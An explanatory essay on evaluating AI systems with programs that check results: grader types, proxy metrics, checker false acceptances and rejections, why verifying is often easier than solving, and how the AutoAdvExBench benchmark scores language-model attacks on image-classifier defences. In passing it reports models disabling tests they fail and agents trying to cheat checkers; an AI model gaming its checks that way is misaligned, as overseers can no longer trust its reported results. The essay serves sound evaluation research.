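# Evaluating AI by direct computation: mechanically verifiable tasks and what their scores show

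## What it means to check success by computation

Evaluation by direct computation tests an AI system by using a program to compute, from the result the system submits, whether it has reached its goal. Neither a person nor a second AI system has to judge the result. Much of the method's appeal is that it is cheap and repeatable. In a few cases, it also has the advantage that the quantity the program computes is exactly what people wanted to know or bring about. In most AI testing, the quantity measured is only a sign of what people care about, and sometimes a poor one.

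### Benchmarks and their graders

Researchers compare AI systems mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon" of interest. Its example is GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct if it is identical to the one in the key. Exact match checks only the answers, so readers have to infer the reasoning from them.

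*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists three kinds of grader that can apply a scoring rule: program code, human experts and other models. The guide is about agents, which are language models that act in steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, but the list fits simpler tests equally well.

A checker, also called a verifier or grader, is a program that takes a submitted result and returns pass, fail or a number. It may compare an answer with a key, run code against tests, or query a database. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, a checker can look up whether the reservation exists. Checkers are fast, and anyone can reproduce their verdicts. According to Anthropic, their weakness is brittleness, since a correct answer may fail if it is in a form the checker's author did not foresee. Human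 experts can handle unforeseen forms, and Anthropic treats expert review as the gold standard for quality, but experts are slow and expensive. A language model can also do the grading, usually with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. It can grade essays and other open-ended work in bulk, but it may return different verdicts on the same text, and evaluators have to calibrate it against people before they rely on it.

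Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching, which a program can do, for at least part of the score. Model judges were used in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0% (a benchmark could use more than one method). The review covers papers only up to 2024, and the balance may well have shifted since. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automated evaluations as those with automatic grading, "often by an LLM" (large language model), so the term covers much more than checking by computation.

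The choice of grader can change the result. *OpenComputer* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software, collected human verdicts on 120 finished attempts, then ran a purpose-written program and a model judge on the same attempts with the same checklists. The program agreed with the human verdict on 113 attempts and the model judge on 95. Part of that gap arises because the model judge worked from screenshots, while the program could read the application's state directly. The count alone does not show whether the program or the people were wrong on the seven attempts where they disagreed.

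### Proxy metrics and the goal itself

The phrase "mechanistically verifiable", as a description of what a benchmark measures, comes from *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper explains that it is hard to measure how good a software engineer an agent is, but much easier to measure what fraction of simple GitHub issues it can resolve. (GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code, and an issue is a fault or request posted there.) The fraction can be calculated because a benchmark such as SWE-bench can run tests on the agent's changes to the code. There is currently no such calculation for how good an engineer the agent is, because good engineers also choose designs that their colleagues can work with and talk clients out of bad ideas, and no agreed formula covers any of these skills. The share of issues resolved is therefore a proxy metric, a quantity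 that people measure in place of the real goal because it is easier to measure.

Carlini and colleagues think proxies are common because few goals can be verified by a program, and they present *AutoAdvExBench* as an exception. An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly, within a stated bound, so that the classifier names it wrongly. A defence, in this setting, is a classifier meant to name such pictures correctly. A researcher attacking a defence wants it to misclassify altered pictures, and checks whether the attack worked by running the defence on those pictures and counting its mistakes, so the count directly measures what the researcher wants. In *AutoAdvExBench*, language models carry out these attacks, and Carlini and colleagues call the benchmark "proxy-free".

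A mechanically verifiable objective, then, is a goal whose achievement a program can establish from the submitted result, with no human or model judgement. ("Mechanically" and "mechanistically" mean the same thing here.)

The claim that the benchmark does without proxies seems right if the goal is only to break a given defence. Carlini and colleagues write that breaking defences is the exact task on which machine learning security researchers write papers, so an agent with superhuman performance would by definition have produced novel research. But they also report that the field does not usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution. Published attacks tend to identify a new kind of failure that breaks eight, ten or thirteen defences at once. The benchmark counts misclassified images to determine whether a defence has been broken, but it does not measure whether anyone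 has learned something from the break. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, too, that attacks on image classifiers differ from the exploits that are common elsewhere in computer security.

Most benchmarks cannot support even the narrow claim. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts them with rulers and scales, because a benchmark score is only an indirect measure of an abstraction such as mathematical ability, which has no definite metric. Proxies also tend to get worse with use. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a metric becomes exploitable once people optimise for it. A team that spends months training an agent to close GitHub issues may end up with an agent that is good only at that task.

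### "Mechanistic" in the older sense

Mechanical verification is unrelated to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that doesn't deal with scoring, despite the similar names. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of "mechanistic" in that field. The strictest refers to the causal mechanisms inside a neural network that turn its input into its output, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. A checker examines only the submitted result, so it would give an altered picture the same verdict whether a human attacker had changed it by hand or a language model had produced it.

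"Mechanistic" in *AutoAdvExBench* means "by a mechanical procedure", which is close to an old term in logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, logicians use "mechanical" as a synonym for "effective", and the key requirement on an effective method is that it demand no insight, intuition or ingenuity. Long division meets this requirement. The requirement also helps to explain why a language model that grades essays falls outside the definition, even though the model's arithmetic is mechanical. Nobody has reduced "well argued" to a series of steps, and evaluators use the model to supply the judgement that the rubric leaves open.

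This idea is more commonly called "verifiable". *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which deals with benchmarks for tool-using agents, counts a task as verifiable if an automatic check can establish success without subjective judgement. The word has a similar meaning in model training, where developers reward a model for good output. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) contrasts verifiable tasks, such as mathematics problems with a definite answer, with non-verifiable ones, where the criteria are matters of taste or creativity. GSM8K is verifiable by either definition, but it is also a proxy for mathematical reasoning, so a benchmark can easily be verifiable without being proxy-free.

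### How a checker can err

Anyone who unlocks a phone with a fingerprint is using a checker. The phone compares the new scan with a stored record, computes a similarity score, and opens if the score is above a threshold. Opening for a stranger is a false acceptance, and refusing the owner is a false rejection. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that lowering the threshold makes false acceptances more likely, while raising it makes false rejections more likely. On the article's illustrative figures, a good compromise might admit a stranger once in 10,000 attempts and refuse the owner once in 100,000.

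The terms carry over directly. A checker for AI work commits a false acceptance when it passes a result that does not meet the task's requirements, and a false rejection when it fails a result that does. Anthropic gives a case that looks like the latter. Its model Claude Opus 4.5, at work on a test problem about booking a flight, found a loophole in the booking policy and came up with a better solution for the user than the test allowed for, and so failed. (Whether this is strictly a false rejection depends on whether "the task's requirements" means what the test's authors wrote down or what the user needed.)

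*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why such errors are hard to avoid. Someone who solves a task needs only one valid solution, but a checker has to accept every valid solution and reject the invalid ones. Its author must therefore separate what the task requires from what merely happens to be true of the solution they had in mind. A phone's maker can at least adjust a threshold, but a checker that compares strings or runs tests often has none, so its author has to find and fix the oversights one at a time. These fixes can introduce new errors, since a stricter test may reject a good answer along with a bad one.

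The error rates for phones also assume that people present their own fingers. Using a mould of the owner's fingerprint is an attack on the system, which NIST treats as a separate problem with its own measurements. AI systems can also cheat on their tests, and a low error rate on honest attempts doesn't guarantee against this. For example, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists, among other shortcuts, models that disable the tests they are failing.

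### Two questions about any score

Whether a program can decide if a system succeeded is a separate question from whether the program checks for what people want, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the other.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, make a similar distinction for tests of agents. An evaluation has outcome validity if a positive result indicates that the agent completed the task. It lacks this when, for example, an incorrect change to a program passes because the tests are incomplete. An evaluation has task validity when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, so a shortcut makes the task invalid. One customer-service benchmark includes deliberately impossible airline requests, and an agent that returns nothing passes them without knowing any ticketing rules. These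 criteria match the two questions closely but not exactly, because Zhu and colleagues are concerned with what a task shows about an ability, whereas a person who wants a defence broken may not much care which ability was used to break it.

Four examples fill the four possible positions.

| | A program can decide success | Success takes someone's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict concerns the goal itself | Accuracy on attacked images | Expert-reviewed report |
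| The verdict concerns a proxy | Multiple-choice exam | User-satisfaction rating |

A program can grade a multiple-choice exam almost without error, because it just compares one letter with another, but the exam is only a proxy for the ability of interest. MMLU, a large collection of such questions, is a standard example. According to Carlini and colleagues, model scores on it rose from 43% to 90% in three years, past human performance, yet people don't hire doctors or lawyers to answer multiple-choice questions. The evaluator's choices also affect the score, since the same paper mentions accuracy swings of around 20% depending on exactly how one runs the test.

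The expert-reviewed report is the reverse case. An experienced analyst who reads a market survey directly judges the quality the client wants. No program can replace the analyst, because "comprehensive" and "well-sourced" mean different things for a market survey and a scientific report, as Anthropic observes, and experts may disagree about a particular piece of work. The analyst judges the right thing, but a second review may reach a different verdict. A hurried reviewer who counts the references and skims the rest is using a proxy for quality.

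A user-satisfaction rating is one person's opinion, so using software to average a million ratings does not check success by computation. The ratings also measure how pleased people were rather than whether the system helped, and people can be pleased with a confident answer that is wrong or annoyed by a correct one they did not want to hear.

These positions depend on the stated goal. The rating moves up a row if a company wants only satisfied customers, and accuracy on attacked images moves down a row if the goal is to learn whether some product is secure against everything an intruder might try. Most disputes over whether a benchmark "really" measures what matters are disputes over which goal its users had in mind, and a checker cannot resolve those.

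The two questions are logically independent, but the answer to the first influences how evaluators deal with the second. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate grading creates pressure to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what evaluators want to know, and it advises them to make that decision explicitly. The pressure is partly economic. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of AI evaluation, and recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

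## What makes an objective mechanically checkable

A program can decide success for only some goals, and much depends on how carefully the task is written. Much of the practical advice on writing such tasks comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line. Volunteers propose the tasks and reviewers decide which to accept. Users found faulty tasks in the first version, and in November 2025 the Terminal-Bench team wrote that they were not satisfied with its level of verification.

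*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), written by one of the reviewers, lists seven rules. A task must be verifiable, well-specified, solvable, difficult, both realistic and valuable, outcome-verified (graded on what the agent produced) and robust (the same at any time and on any suitable machine). Difficulty, realism and value determine whether a task is worth setting, but they don't affect whether a checker can mark it. The other rules, together with faults researchers have found in working checkers, suggest five conditions for mechanical checking.

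### The goal is a function of the submitted result

To be mechanically checkable, an objective must be stated as a property of the submitted result alone, for example "Find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051." Bercovich gives "Make this game more fun" as an example of a task that reviewers should reject. Fun depends on who is playing, so it can't be determined from the game's files.

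The result can be much more complex than a number. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has tasks whose results are database snapshots, musical scores, designs for mechanical parts or formal proofs. To check results like these, a task's author may have to combine several smaller tests into one function. Bercovich's *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), an earlier guideline, describes a task in which the agent had to install Windows XP on a simulated computer. The checker searched the virtual disk for 12 specific Windows files, looked for an account picture that exists only if the set-up scripts have run, and compared a screenshot with pictures of the login screen, requiring at least 85% similarity. It would be hard to pass all these tests without installing Windows, but Bercovich had to choose the 85% threshold because the goal doesn't specify one.

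A check computed only from the final result cannot grade the method used to reach it. For example, Bercovich says a task can't tell the agent to edit a file with emacs, because vim, another editor, is also allowed and the finished file looks the same either way. A task may restrict the method only to prevent cheating. Anthropic gives similar advice, having found that tests for a particular sequence of steps are too rigid. If a client cares about the method (for example, that a website stayed online during a repair), the task writer has to include a record of it, such as a log, in the result.

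The Terminal-Bench team can also correct a checker and re-grade stored results, but if it changes the instructions, it has to run the agents again.

### The verdict is cheap, and the same on every run

A completed sudoku takes seconds to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, contrasts cases like this with a proposed diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to state but years to test on a general population. The diet has a definite effect on health, and the only difficulty is the time needed to measure it.

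For repeatability, Bercovich wants reviewers to be able to re-run a checker hundreds of times without a crash or a timeout. Tasks should also avoid live external services and software whose version may change. For example, a checker that looks up the current exchange rate on a website could fail an answer it passed the day before.

A checker may also return no verdict. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four programs that compare mathematical answers with a key. One returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the correct answers submitted, because it could not parse the rest. If evaluators count a crash as a fail, those correct answers become false rejections, and a checker that crashes on wrong answers is credited with rejecting them. Xin therefore recommends reporting how often a checker reaches a verdict as well as how often the verdict is right.

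Even a perfectly repeatable checker can produce unstable scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous computing resources. That noise comes from the agent's run, not the checker. Bercovich met a related problem with word2vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers. In a good word2vec model, subtracting "woman" from "queen" and adding "man" should give a result near "king". Over 25 runs, "king" was always among the nearest 75 words, but its rank varied from 1 to 40. A checker that required "king" to be in the top ten would return the same result every time on any one model, but an agent that did everything correctly might pass or fail by luck.

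### Every valid solution passes

To check a factorisation of 8051, a program multiplies the proposed factors. It accepts 83 and 97 in either order, whatever method the solver used.

Many checkers that compare an answer with a key reject some correct answers because of how they are written. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a program that compares text character by character will treat them as different. Xin tested four checkers by rewriting correct answers in ways that kept their meaning, so any rejection was an error. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. The causes of failure were usually trivial. In one program, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a full stop after an expression could cause a rejection. Real models don't produce these variants at equal rates, so the figures are not estimates of how far benchmark scores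 are wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) adds that checkers based on written rules also struggle with context such as units of measurement.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of checker errors and conclude that rule-based answer checkers fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. In one audit they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

Flaws in a test can have a large effect on its scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computational results. A researcher then found that the grading penalised "96.12" where the answer key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after corrections and with less restrictive software around the model. Anthropic doesn't say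 how much each change contributed.

In programming tasks, according to Bercovich, the problem is usually a checker that its author wrote by working backwards from one solution. For example, one task required the agent to set Linux file permissions so that only certain people could perform certain operations. One group of tests tried the operations as different users. Another inspected the permission settings directly and may have rejected settings that looked different but had the same effect.

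To detect this fault, Bercovich suggests temporarily adding the method and some hints to the instructions, then seeing whether a well-guided agent can pass. If it can, the checker is fair at least to people who use that method. If it still can't, the checker is suspect. Bercovich's solvability rule normally requires a solution from the task's author, but that is weaker evidence of fairness because it proves only that the checker accepts one valid result.

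### Every invalid solution fails

A checker must also reject incorrect solutions, because one that passes everything never rejects a valid one. The Terminal-Bench team's call for tasks sets both requirements by saying that a solution should pass if and only if it correctly completes the task. Bercovich, in slightly softer wording, asks for a program that is "all-but-guaranteed" to detect errors and accept correct solutions.

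Multiplication meets this condition for factors, since no wrong pair has the product 8051. One of the programs in Xin's audit does not meet it for whole-number answers. It accepts an answer *a* when its relative distance from the key *k* is small enough:

|*a* − *k*| / *k* ≤ 0.0001

If an answer is too large by exactly one, the left side is 1/*k*, which is within the limit when *k* is 10,000 or more. So the program rejects 9,001 when the correct answer is 9,000, but accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. In Xin's tests, among the cases where the program reached a verdict, it accepted all the off-by-one answers when *k* was at least 10,000 and none when *k* was smaller.

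A stricter tolerance would fix this, but it would also reject some correct answers that had been rounded. The relative distance between 96.12 and 96.124991 is about 0.00005, so the rule that accepts 10,001 would also have accepted the rounded answer on CORE-Bench. Counts should be exact, but people round measurements, so no single tolerance suits both. The task's author has to know which kind of number the task calls for.

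Because honest attempts may never expose a gap of this kind, the Terminal-Bench reviewers also run agents that try to cheat.

### The task text states everything the checker requires

Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench found a problem with unstated file paths. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it at a particular path, an agent can fail even if it follows the instructions. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had tasks that told agents to reach a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions were penalised and did worse than those that ignored the stated goal.

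Bercovich offers a thought experiment for finding such gaps. Two experts read the task description and each writes a checker. If the description is good enough, anything that passes one checker will also pass the other. The programs can differ. For 8051, one expert might multiply the two factors and the other might divide by each in turn. But if the task said only "find two whole numbers whose product is 8051", one expert might accept 1 and 8051 and the other might not. The disagreement would show that the description was missing the condition "greater than 1".

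Keles, writing about software verification, doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system. Bercovich's standard requires only the same verdicts, not the same tests, so the objection matters little for a task like factoring. It matters more for a large program, because two experts would probably test different behaviours, and a faulty program could pass one set of tests and fail the other. Anthropic proposes an easier standard, that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a result. Agreement shows only that the text is clear, because both experts may share a mistake.

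Instructions don't need to state every assumption. A language model reviewing one task flagged the instructions as insufficient because a test assumed that a person was shorter than three metres, which Bercovich considers perfectly reasonable. Each detail added to the instructions is also another thing that the tests might miss or contradict. Long instructions can also change what the task measures. If an agent fails because it put a dollar sign in a field meant for a plain number, the task has tested its attention to formatting.

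Review doesn't catch every flaw in a task. Terminal-Bench 3.0 launched with 74 tasks that had been through expert review and trial runs, but the team still had to fix 19 unreliable or badly specified tasks for version 4.0.

### Why checking is often easier than solving

The number 8051 comes from a mathematics contest that the number theorist Carl Pomerance entered at high school, around 1960. As Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls, contestants had five minutes to factor it without a calculator. The plain method is to try possible divisors up to the square root of 8051, which is about 90. Someone who tries only primes (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) fails 22 times before reaching 83. There is also a clever method:

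8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Pomerance failed to factor 8051 in time because he spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick before starting on the divisions. Checking the answer takes one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8300 − 249 = 8051.

The solver has to search, and the length of the search depends on luck and insight. The checker's work is the same however the solver found the factors. Pomerance points out that mathematicians can therefore use a factoring method without first proving that it works in general, because they can easily check any factor it produces. The gap widens as the numbers grow. A 129-digit number published as a challenge resisted factoring until 1994, but if someone proposes two factors of about 65 digits each, checking them by hand takes roughly 4,000 single-digit multiplications. (Nobody has proved that factoring has to be slow. The gap reflects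 the methods people know.)

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Wei observes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

Preparation can make checking easier. A competition problem may be hard to mark from scratch but trivial with an answer key, and good test cases save a grader from reading code line by line. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that a program can check unaided from those it can check only with privileged information, such as a known answer. The difference matters for unsolved problems. A program can confirm newly found factors by multiplying them, but an answer key, which may contain errors, exists only if someone has already solved the problem.

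Wei makes a stronger claim about training, that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

### When checking is the harder part

People believe that checking is easier than solving partly because of the examples they consider. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. This belief, known as P ≠ NP, concerns only problems in NP, which are quick to check by definition.

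Suppose instead that the task is to write a program that halts, meaning it eventually finishes rather than running forever. One line of code is enough. But a classic theorem of computer science shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. So no checker for this task can pass every valid submission and fail every invalid one.

One solution is for the checker to pass only programs without loops or recursion. It would then never pass a program that runs forever, but it would reject many that halt. The task's author can fix this by requiring solvers either to avoid both or to attach a proof that the program halts. Rejecting a program that does neither is then no longer an error, because the program doesn't meet the task's requirements.

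The same remedy works for a task such as "produce a large number that is the product of exactly two primes". The solver can pick two primes and multiply them, but a checker that receives only the product may have to factor it. If the instructions also require the solver to submit the two primes, the check is easy.

This works less well against a submitter who wants to deceive, because a fault can be hidden anywhere in a program and the checker has to guard every part. Optimists reply that a fault is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, even in programs written for contests in disguising malicious code. Sceptics answer that people seldom hear about the faults nobody noticed, so a shortage of known faults that are hard to confirm is weak evidence. Optimists can still search for such faults, for instance ones that take an expert ten hours to confirm. But the user of a program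 that has to be safe needs to know that no faults remain, and confirming reported faults never establishes that.

### "There is" and "for all"

One example is enough to prove a claim that something exists. Such an example is called a witness, and it proves the claim once someone has checked it. The number 83 is a witness that 8051 is not prime, and an input that makes a program crash is a witness that the program has a fault.

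A claim about all inputs usually has no such witness. A million correct sums do not prove that a program adds any two numbers correctly, although one wrong sum disproves it. A computer can try every case when there are few enough, such as the 65,536 pairs of 8-digit binary numbers. With 64 digits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, and testing a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier names correctly under every allowed alteration, involves the same kind of claim.

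A proof can sometimes settle questions about a program that testing can't. But as the programming newsletter Computer Things explains, Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs do, so no bug finder can work perfectly on every program. People can still prove facts about a particular program, although this may take a lot of time and effort. A program can check a written proof, so the proof can serve as a witness even for a claim about all inputs.

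Many benchmark tasks contain both kinds of claim. "Write a program that sorts any list" asks for one program that works for all lists. The agent supplies the program, but the checker tries it on only perhaps a few dozen lists. This fits Gupta and Joshi's finding that program tests err mostly by accepting wrong solutions, whereas answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct ones. Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly seems too generous for the same reason, since a visitor can see that a page loads but not that the site keeps every user's password safe.

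Wei also gives the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. An arrangement proves that a hexagon of a certain size is big enough, but not that a smaller one is impossible. To make the task checkable, an author can ask for an arrangement that beats the current record, which a program can check from the arrangement alone.

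## Measuring accuracy on adversarial images

A single misclassified picture proves that a classifier can be fooled, and checking it takes one run of the classifier. *AutoAdvExBench* requires an agent to produce 1,000 altered pictures per defence, and the score depends on how many of them the defence still classifies correctly. The count is hard to dispute. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which pictures to allow, which defences to include and how low the count has to fall.

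### What an attacker may change

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. Each pixel of a colour picture has three, for the brightness of red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Let *x* be a picture of class *y* (a frog, say), and let *f* be a classifier that takes a picture and returns a class. An attacker adds a perturbation *δ*, which is a list of changes, one for each number in *x*. The conditions for an adversarial example are then:

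*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, with |*δ*ⱼ| ≤ *ε* for every *j*

Here *δ*ⱼ is the change to the *j*th number and *ε* is the perturbation bound. Without a bound the task would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the photograph of the frog with one of a lorry.

Carlini and colleagues use the customary bounds. For CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes), *ε* is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a brightness of 120 out of 255 can become anything from 112 to 128. For MNIST (handwritten digits), *ε* is 0.3, nearly ten times as much. The bound applies to each brightness value separately, and an attacker may change all of them at once.

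Some defences train the classifier on adversarial examples. Others use a second classifier to detect and reject altered images, or try to remove the perturbation before classifying the image.

For each defence, the agent can receive the paper describing it, its source code, the bound, 1,000 pictures to attack, and a correct "forward pass", a function that takes a picture and returns the defended classifier's output. The agent then returns 1,000 altered pictures. It can use any tools, unlimited computing time and any number of failed attempts. In principle, it could edit the pixels directly instead of writing an attack program. In early experiments, agents with access to the paper did no better than those without it and sometimes did worse, apparently because they got stuck long before the description could help.

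### From pictures to a score

The check has two steps. The first is to compare each altered picture with the original and confirm that no number has moved by more than *ε*. A picture that fails this test can't count as a success for the attacker, whatever class the defence gives it. The second is to run the defence on the altered pictures and count the correct answers:

accuracy under attack = (number of pictures *i* with *f*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ) / 1,000

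Lower accuracy on adversarial images means a more successful attack. The measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the defence's robust accuracy, since a better attack might reduce it further.

The first step is easy to get wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) concerns a defence that combines a classifier's answers at several image resolutions. Other researchers had attacked it and reported almost no robustness. According to the note, their perturbations were substantially larger than 8/255, and an attack that kept to the bound left a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. If that is right, a checker that only counted wrong answers would have made a false acceptance. The comparison can also be too strict. Attacks often use the whole allowance, so a rounding error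 in the last decimal place could push a valid image over the limit. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), for example, the largest change was exactly 8/255 in every condition.

Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken when its accuracy under attack is less than half its accuracy on the unaltered pictures, called its clean accuracy. If a defence has a clean accuracy of 86%, the threshold is 43%. An attack that leaves 390 of the 1,000 pictures correctly named (39%) breaks the defence, but one that leaves 440 (44%) does not.

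Both counts are exact for those 1,000 pictures. But anyone who relies on the defence cares about pictures in general, and the 1,000 are only a sample. If the true accuracy under an attack is *p*, the standard error of the measured accuracy on *n* pictures is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 percentage points. The usual 95% range for the first attack is therefore 36% to 42%, which is entirely below the threshold. For the second it is about 41% to 47%, which includes the threshold. If the true figure were 44%, about one sample in four would come out below 43% and the defence would count as broken.

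In the March 2025 preprint of the paper, one of the attacking systems left a defence with 45.9% accuracy, just above the 45.7% threshold for a break. If the defence had misclassified three more images, the attack would have counted as a break.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses a different score, which leaves out every picture that the classifier got wrong before the attack. With a clean accuracy of 86%, 860 of 1,000 pictures remain, and an attack after which 390 are still correct has fooled 470 of them, or 55%. An attacker that does nothing scores zero. As long as the pictures that were wrong at the start stay wrong, an attack breaks the defence by Carlini and colleagues' rule exactly when it fools more than half of the remaining pictures, so the two methods agree on which defences are broken but report different percentages.

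### One number or a curve

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting every defence's accuracy under attack, from lowest to highest, rather than reducing an agent's performance to one number. If someone insists on a single figure, they suggest reporting the average accuracy under attack and the number of defences broken.

The average and the count could each mislead. If every defence has a clean accuracy of 86%, one attacker might bring all of them down to exactly 43%, while another brings half of them down to zero and has no effect on the rest. Both attackers average 43%, but the first has broken no defences and the second has broken half. The plot would show the difference, as a flat line for the first and a step for the second. The count doesn't measure how far accuracy falls, so taking a defence from 86% to 44% adds nothing to it, and taking one to zero adds no more than any other break.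 In the preprint, two OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, each broke three real defences, but their averages were 76.6% and 78.5%.

Those averages should also be compared with the 85.8% that an agent would score by returning every picture untouched. That score is below 100% because the classifiers make mistakes on ordinary pictures too. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, averaged 72.7%, so its attacks lowered accuracy by about 13 points, not 27. Some attacks raised accuracy. When GPT-4o attacked a defence that tries to clean the picture first, the defence's accuracy went from 85.3% to 86.8%.

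### Where the defences came from

Finding defences to attack took far more work than writing the checker. Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers, almost everything uploaded to a large preprint archive in ten years. A simple statistical filter picked out just over 10,000 that might concern attacks on machine learning, and GPT-4o narrowed these to 1,652 that might describe defences. The researchers reviewed these by hand and kept 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another.

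The last requirement keeps one good idea from being counted as dozens of breaks. Adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples, has dozens of variants, and an attack on one would probably work on the others. Someone has to decide which variants are different enough to include, so the benchmark depends on human judgement, although the checking does not.

Carlini and colleagues could not get most of the 211 to run within a few hours, usually because the code relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. They got 46 papers working, about a fifth, which gave them 51 implementations because some papers propose several defences and some defences exist in more than one version. The set therefore favours defences whose code still runs, and these may not be typical of the literature.

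Carlini and colleagues added 24 defences from a self-study course that Google publishes for people learning to test robustness. These also come from the research literature, but were rewritten for the course to be as simple and easy to analyse as possible. Carlini and colleagues compare them to "capture the flag" challenges, the puzzles that security professionals use for practice. The checker treats both groups identically, so any difference in scores must come from the defences and their code.

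### Exercises and real code

The difference was large. The version of the paper that Carlini and colleagues presented in July 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives these shares of defences broken:

| Attacker | Exercise-style defences | Real implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |

Anyone who had seen only the exercise scores would have thought the two Claude models about equally good. With 24 exercises, the gap between 75% and 79% is a single defence. On real code, Opus 4 broke more than twice as many as Sonnet 3.5. The preprint has an even more awkward comparison. Claude Sonnet 3.7 broke fewer exercises than Sonnet 3.5 (13 against 18) but more real defences. Its count on the real ones was 11 of 51, while the preprint gives Sonnet 3.5's count as 6 in one place and 9 in another,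 so the order is the same on either figure. (The ICML percentages are the better guide to size, though 13% and 30% don't correspond exactly to whole numbers out of 51, and the conference version may use a slightly different set.)

So the exercises are a proxy for the real task, even though a program scores both in the same way and makes no more mistakes on the exercises. The exercise scores can even rank models in the wrong order.

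Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to the state of real research code, where the weakness may be buried among a thousand irrelevant lines. The code's age also contributes. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and the agents spent most of their time calling functions that don't exist in that version. If all 16 are among the 51 real implementations, as seems likely, Sonnet 3.7 broke 11 of the other 35, or 31%. That is still far below its 54% on the exercises, so old software explains only part of the gap. People could disagree about whether trouble with an old library should count against an agent. Such a failure is weak evidence about whether the agent understands adversarial examples, but a researcher who wanted one of those defences broken would still have no attack.

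The scores also depend on the software around the model. When Carlini and colleagues gave Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o and o1 the code and paper for each defence and asked for an attack, the models broke none of the defences, even with eight attempts. When the models could see the results and fix their programs over 30 rounds, they broke three defences between them. The higher scores came from an agent that Carlini and colleagues designed for this benchmark. Models trained to reason at length before answering generally did worse with this agent, so a table of scores by model measures each model and the agent together.

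All these results date from 2025, and scores for newer models on the same benchmark are hard to find, so the results don't show the limit of what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026), which extends this line of work to attacks on language models, describes agents that devised new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

### Grading the steps in between

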